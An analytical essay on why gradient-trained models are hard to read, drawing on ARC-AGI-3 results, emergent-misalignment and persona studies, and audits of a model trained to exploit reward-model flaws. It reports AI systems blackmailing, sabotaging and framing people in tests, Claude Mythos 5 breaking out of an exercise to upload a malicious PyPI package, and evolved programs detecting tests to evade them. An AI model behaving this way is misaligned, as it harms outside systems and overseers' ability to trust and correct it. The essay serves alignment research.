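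ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests this with simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. A model has to explore, work out the rules, decide what the goal is and reach it. The score compares the number of actions it takes with the number people take. People can solve every game, but in March the leading models all scored under 1%. These are some later results, the last of them as ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, announced it in November:

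| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games (July 2026) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

For comparison, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet moved his forecast for general intelligence earlier in response to GPT-6 Astra, saying that progress was twice as fast as he had expected.

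Gradient-trained models can now handle at least the kind of unfamiliar problems found in the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a major milestone but does not call the model generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

Chollet may still have been right about pretraining. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, cites a March 2025 survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to reach general intelligence. But developers have done more than enlarge pretraining. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four sources of progress that have all kept working: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models reason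 for longer before they answer, and the software around them. Reinforcement learning also adjusts a language model's weights by gradient descent, using a reward instead of the next token, so a plateau in pretraining would not mean that gradient training had plateaued.

### What the surrounding software contributes

The software around a model, called a harness, determines which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's two scores came from the same weights.

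OpenAI read GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found out why it had done so badly. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to figure out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, the score nearly tripled and Sol wrote a sixth as much text.

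Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. On the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its effort setting. When its reasoning was retained, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

The harness cannot explain all of the improvement, however. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the unpublished games and Astra scored 62.7%, so the better model added 55 points. Switching Astra to the adapted harness at the same effort setting added another 36 points. The adapted harness contains no knowledge of the games, but it lets the model keep what it has worked out for itself.

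Other harnesses add tools. Strands Agents reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. ARC Prize (2026) announced that a mid-2026 prize for open entries went to a small language model that plays each game by writing and running Python. In another of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could also run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict the patrols, then a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Ordinary search programs did part of the work here, but a gradient-trained network wrote them.

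Gradient training is therefore enough for these games only if the trained network is combined with fairly ordinary software. ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should need only the standard harness, but even GPT-6.2 Astra scores well below perfect with it.

The two harnesses also differ in what outsiders can read. On the standard one, Astra chose which notes to carry forward and invented a compact notation for them. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is an ordered plan of three changes to two mechanisms. On the adapted harness, the testers could not see the reasoning Astra carried forward. OpenAI chose to restrict this access, which would not stop it from reading the reasoning itself. But even the visible notes record only what Astra concluded about a game, not how its weights produced that conclusion.

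In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. He considers the robustness of this ability the main unknown. But critics of pure neural networks had expected engineers to supply the symbols, and in this case a network produced them.

### Few examples, and learning after deployment

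With its reasoning retained, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that solved the games might need far more exploration than a person. So within a new game, the gap between people and AI in learning from little experience has closed.

Astra had already trained on trillions of words before it played those games. People also bring years of experience to a new game, but they have read far less than that. If general intelligence means learning as efficiently as a person does over a whole lifetime, these results don't show that gradient training has achieved it.

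In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models learn to imitate what people write, when an intelligent system should act, see what happens and learn from the result. He was also unsure whether they are an example of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but depend on human knowledge in the form of text. Sutton had already called for agents that "can discover like we can" in his 2019 essay.

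Reinforcement learning answers part of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits it alongside pretraining, and a model that is rewarded when its proof or program works is learning from the consequences of its attempts. But this learning happens before release. Astra's weights don't change while it plays, so whatever it learns about a game exists only in its notes and retained reasoning, and summarizing a long history loses detail. Developers have so far compensated for the lack of learning after deployment by giving models better records. This was enough for games that last a few hours but may not be for a job that takes a person a year to learn, which the ARC games do not test.

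### The physical world

LeCun's objection has held up best. In Nam (2026), *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he points out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself in all conditions, which a teenager learns to do in hours. In Jo (2026), *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*, he contrasts these limits with AI's ability to prove theorems and pass professional exams. At Brown University (2026), he called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He wants systems with a world model that can predict the results of their own actions.

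One of LeCun's arguments is a calculation, which 杨 (2026) sets out in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 MB a second:

text: 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 TB

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 TB

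LeCun concludes that text alone can never produce human-level AI. But a language model's training text and the visual data a young child receives are about the same size, so the amount of data does little to support his conclusion, and the argument has to rest on what text leaves out. Much of the visual data is also repetitive, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next. People who are blind from birth receive none of it and are as intelligent as anyone else, though they do have touch, sound and movement.

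Astra predicted what its actions would do in worlds it had never seen, which counts against a broad reading of LeCun's view. Those worlds were flat and had fixed rules, so this is weak evidence about physical tasks such as folding laundry.

According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM...* (Cadot, 2026), LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in October that a small model with the right data represented the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If this result holds widely, developers have been relying too much on size and text. It would not be evidence against gradient descent, which is also used to train LeCun's world models, so it does not support replacing that method because of its opacity.

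### Mathematics and expert knowledge

Progress has been fastest where results can be checked by computer or against an answer key. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, the best score in the benchmark's early 2025 paper was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

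A proof that nobody had found before can't be in a model's training data, whereas an exam score might reflect wide reading. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. LeCun told the reporters in Seoul that current AI replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software.

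VentureBeat adds that people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Proofs also allow a kind of trial and error that most work does not, because a checker can reject any number of failed attempts without consequences. Marcus expects recent models to remain best in such areas and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, speeding up research without becoming dramatically different in nature.

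The general claim that gradient-trained systems cannot reason about anything new no longer fits the evidence. Physical skill, learning over months, and work without a clear test of success remain open questions. Most of the remaining objections are to what developers train models on, or to fixing the weights at release, rather than to gradient descent itself.

### Reachable and advisable

These scores don't show that people can rely on models trained this way. Benchmarks, like training, measure outputs, so a high score reveals little about a model's internal structure. The gradient-trained copy of the Picbreeder skull matched its target almost perfectly, but its internal structure was still fragmented. Marcus similarly complains that, without knowing how Astra works, he is less confident about what it can and can't do and what new risks it brings.

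The danger Yudkowsky describes comes from very capable systems that nobody understands, so his argument never depended on gradient training failing. A weak system that nobody understands is mostly a nuisance. His warning therefore becomes more urgent each time gradient-trained systems gain an ability they lacked. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything better than people, is a real possibility in 2027, and has not seen a plan that would make it likely to go well if it arrives then.

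On the other side, developers cannot adopt a readable method until someone knows how to build one. One of the best recent attempts is AlexNot, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Instead of a neural network, it uses an evolutionary search to find short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, and people can read every step of its reasoning. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark before the games, at a cost of $0.000035 each. That score is impressive at such a low price, and about the same as the leading entries in the 2025 contest achieved on its private puzzles. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and can also write software and discuss tax law. Case and Danger suggest hybrids and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Combining AlexNot with a neural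 system raised its score in the contest to 31.53%.

Comparing AlexNot with language models is not a fair test of what readable methods could do with similar resources, because two people built AlexNot, while companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on language models. Going by the bitter lesson, the thing to look for is whether a readable system keeps improving as it gets more computation. But the possibility of a readable rival doesn't much help anyone deciding what to build this year.

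The lack of a rival to gradient training is a good argument against switching methods, but a weaker one against waiting, which is what Christiano proposes. Developers could also limit opaque models to tasks where people can check the output, such as proofs and short programs. Either choice would delay or rule out some uses of general systems, including some of the research that might make them readable. Whether that loss is acceptable depends largely on how dangerous the models are, and LeCun and Christiano disagree about that even more than about what gradient training can achieve.

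## What each explanation predicts about behaviour

A model can be hard to read and still behave well, so opacity alone does not show how dangerous it is. But each explanation of opacity suggests how models will behave. If gradient descent selects for correct outputs regardless of how a network produces them, developers choose neither a model's goals nor what its neurons do. The model may then act on unintended goals in situations that training did not cover. If a model has structure that better tools can read, researchers should be increasingly able to foresee problems as tools improve. If the subject matter causes the opacity, an equally capable system built by another method should surprise people about as often.

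| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Models acquire goals and habits that nobody chose, and systems built in other ways do so less | Developers can reliably set how a model behaves in new situations, or other systems surprise people just as much |
| Tools | Readings of a model's internals foretell its behaviour, and do so better as tools improve | Better tools keep explaining behaviour only after other methods have revealed it |
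| Subject matter | Any equally capable system produces similar surprises | An equally capable system built another way is much more predictable |

There is no equally capable system to compare with language models, so the evidence has to come from experiments on the models themselves and from much simpler systems.

### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky supports the prediction about unintended goals with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. It shaped human brains, yet people do not try to spread their genes as widely as possible. They use contraception, and they love ice cream, which combines more sugar, salt and fat than any food their distant ancestors could find. Yudkowsky concludes that optimising a system for one thing can give it a different goal, and that the difference may become obvious only when circumstances change.

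Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that evolution changes the genome, which determines how a brain learns, much as training code determines how a network learns. Evolution can't adjust what a particular person has learned, but gradient descent can adjust what a network has learned because it changes the weights themselves. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have selected them for caring about it, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value.

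Pope adds that ancient and modern people are separate learners with different experiences, so comparing them does not show how one trained system behaves in a new setting. People learn to like ice cream because eating it is rewarding. The lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding bad actions. Pope admits this is hard, because rewards often come from another trained network, and nobody knows exactly what that network rewards.

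Pope and Yudkowsky agree that training a network on an objective does not necessarily make it want that objective. Pope thinks that it almost never does, and that language models predict text without wanting to predict it well. They disagree about whether developers can control what a model does value. Pope expects the training data to shape those values fairly directly.

### Insecure code and praise for dictators

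In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Afterwards the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

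Nobody had rewarded the models for praising dictators, so avoiding rewards for that particular behaviour would not have prevented it. The training-method explanation predicts surprises of this kind. But a model might also be drawing a reasonable conclusion about whoever wrote the examples. Suppose it starts with a 1% chance that the author is malicious, and a malicious author is twice as likely as an ordinary one to write each insecure example. Ten independent examples multiply the odds by 2^10:

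odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 1,024 ≈ 10.3, which is a probability of about 91%

If the code is for a security class, an ordinary author is just as likely to write it, and the probability stays at 1%.

A program that people could read in full might make the same calculation, then answer other questions as a malicious author would. In that case, emergent misalignment would fit the subject-matter explanation just as well. Alternatively, the updates that teach a model to write bad code might happen to disturb weights that affect other behaviour, which would be a clearer fault of gradient training. Researchers can look inside the models to see which account is closer to the truth.

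### Personas inside the models

OpenAI found features for "misaligned personas" that become more active in models with emergent misalignment. Pushing a model's activations toward one of these features made the model behave worse, and pushing them away from it made the model behave better. Some models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used sparse autoencoders to find such features in four open models. By changing a single feature, they could make a normal model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They concluded that text on these subjects is not enough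 to cause the effect, which also depends on the structure of the responses or on phrasing typical of AI models.

Nadaf looked for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the residual stream had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated topics and identified the four main directions of difference for each. The directions for different topics overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

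Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing the persona directions from its activations. If h is the residual stream and v is a direction of length 1, the calculation is:

new h = h − (overlap of h with v) × v

Removing a direction from a vector deletes the vector's component along that direction, so removing (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Removing the persona directions cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. In a separate test, adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

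These results favour the idea that fine-tuning draws on a character the model already represents. Any system that learned to predict the same stories would have to represent their villains, whatever its training method. Qureshi (2026) reports that Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, considers stronger models more vulnerable. His view fits this idea, since a stronger model could infer more about an author from the same examples.

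But Nadaf studied only one model, and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The study also did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of the model's answers were judged misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after fine-tuning on the same code in an educational setting.

The persona studies also support the tools explanation, because researchers found a few directions that control a complicated change in behaviour. However, they already knew about the behaviour when they looked for its cause. Nadaf, by contrast, used the first training update to predict how much the model's preference for bad answers would shift on each test question. The predictions correlated with the actual shifts at 0.77 to 0.80, even after 375 steps. But they mostly identified questions on which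 the model's preferences shift easily under any training, so a developer could not rely on them to detect that a particular dataset is harmful.

### Finding a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a blind test in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They used invented documents to teach it about 52 such flaws, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to exploit these flaws, including some it had never practised exploiting.

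Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing the objective, so the result does not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

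Later tests come closer to isolating that contribution. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents their natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, and asked them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the descriptions, and could succeed even without the model's training data. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including emergent misalignment.

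This is the kind of progress the tools explanation predicts, on models that nobody had trained to be readable. But a planted objective is probably easier to find than a natural one, because the auditors know something is there and a researcher who has the model from before the planting can look for what changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found an unplanted behaviour before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions suggested the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported this.

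### Teaching a model why

Developers would like good behaviour to spread as widely as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment. As OpenAI observes, they cannot train a model for every situation it will meet. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of making good behaviour generalise. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. This table gives the average rate at which it did so after different kinds of further training:

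| Further training | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

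In the last kind of training, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These examples are much less like the test than the others, yet they worked as well as the best of them with a 28th as much text. Training on advice also reduced misbehaviour in separate audits, which training on situations similar to the test did not. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 19%.

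In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. They suspect that the original model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction often do. The original model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

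These results support Pope's view that training data can shape values, and they count against any claim that gradient training leaves developers with no control. But developers had to find out by experiment which data worked, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why documents worked better than conversations. The order of training also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical alignment training acquired different values because they had been trained on different documents beforehand. No one could have predicted this difference from the alignment data alone.

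The problem persisted in December 2026, when Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, which was one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. Lindsey's remark, like the direct training that failed to carry over to other audits, supports the training-method explanation's prediction that developers do not choose how a model generalises. It is weaker evidence that gradient descent is the cause, because any learner has to guess how far a lesson extends when many rules fit the same examples.

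### What the 2026 incidents revealed

Real incidents are a harder test of internal readings. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated.

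Anthropic's researchers looked for signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. They used natural language autoencoders and a second tool, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. The model explicitly called its surroundings simulated for 234 actions, but the autoencoders' descriptions indicated a real system in 44 of them. According to the second tool, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more prominent than in a control, at 11.6% of positions in the text compared with 8.2%.

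Anthropic concludes that these readings only "weakly" suggest a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it represented internally. Autoencoders can produce false descriptions. Some descriptions of the model's later answers mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but these may just summarise what the model was openly writing. The researchers trust the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more, because they have more experience interpreting them.

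Behavioural experiments produced clearer results. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence only 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed the moment before it committed to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real. It then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

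The incidents do little to confirm the tools explanation. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the internal readings added modest support to conclusions the researchers had mostly reached in other ways. But those audits had never included an exercise with mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, so there might have been nothing unusual to detect, even with a good internal reading.

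Anthropic could also search the transcripts of the model's training, but it found no single root cause. Mild forms of the same biased reasoning appeared in about 2–3% of Mythos 5's training episodes and did not become more common during training. The failure to find one cause resembles what Søgaard calls training-opacity, in which experts cannot trace a finished model's properties back to its data.

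Changes to the training nevertheless had large effects. Mythos 5's training omitted some exercises that teach a model when to stop, partly because Anthropic feared they made the model lazy. A version trained with more of these exercises scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic also tested a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to earn rewards by cheating. The variant attacked a simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models did. Pope would expect both results, because the models' behaviour followed what training had rewarded.

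### Surprises without gradient descent

Evolved programs also find unintended ways to score well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of examples. When one researcher bred simulated creatures for speed, some evolved tall bodies and fell over instead of walking. Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each new variant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying themselves until it was over.

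These programs were far simpler than language models and were not trained by gradient descent. Searching for high scores can therefore produce behaviour that looks like deception, whatever search method is used. If a language model games its training or behaves better in tests, that behaviour is consistent with all three explanations and is not evidence against gradient descent in particular.

The same thing can happen in a system that stores what it learns as readable rules. Before Cyc, Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb and gave them credit for useful discoveries. One of these rules earned a high score by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries. Because the rule was readable, Lenat could see how the trick worked, whereas Anthropic could not find a root cause for what Mythos 5 did. Eurisko was tiny by comparison, though, so the subject-matter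 explanation could also account for the difference.

Readable programs much simpler than Deep Blue can also be hard to predict, even when they are not learning or pursuing a score. In a program called Langton's ant, an imaginary ant walks on a grid of white squares. It turns right on white and left on black, changes the square's colour, and moves forward one square. For about 10,000 steps it leaves an irregular pattern, then it settles into a cycle of 104 steps that carries it away along a diagonal for as long as the program runs. People discovered this by running the program, because it isn't apparent from the rules. A commenter on *Glass box learners want to be black box* notes that a well-understood design can at least rule out particular failures, but a safe design must rule out all of them.

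### What a proof would and would not guarantee

Proofs offer a different kind of predictability, which does not depend on why a model is opaque. Suppose developers prove that the computer running a cybersecurity exercise can send data only to a fixed list of addresses that excludes PyPI. A model on that computer could not reach PyPI, whether it believed its surroundings were simulated, was rationalising or meant to do harm. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

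As with guaranteed safe AI, the proof would hold only if its assumptions matched reality, so an engineer would still have to check the computer's actual connections and the list of addresses.

The proof also would not change how the model behaves once it has access. Many useful jobs require a connection to real systems. For example, a model that maintains Python software has to be able to upload packages to PyPI, so the list of addresses would have to include PyPI. The proof could not stop the model from uploading a malicious package there.
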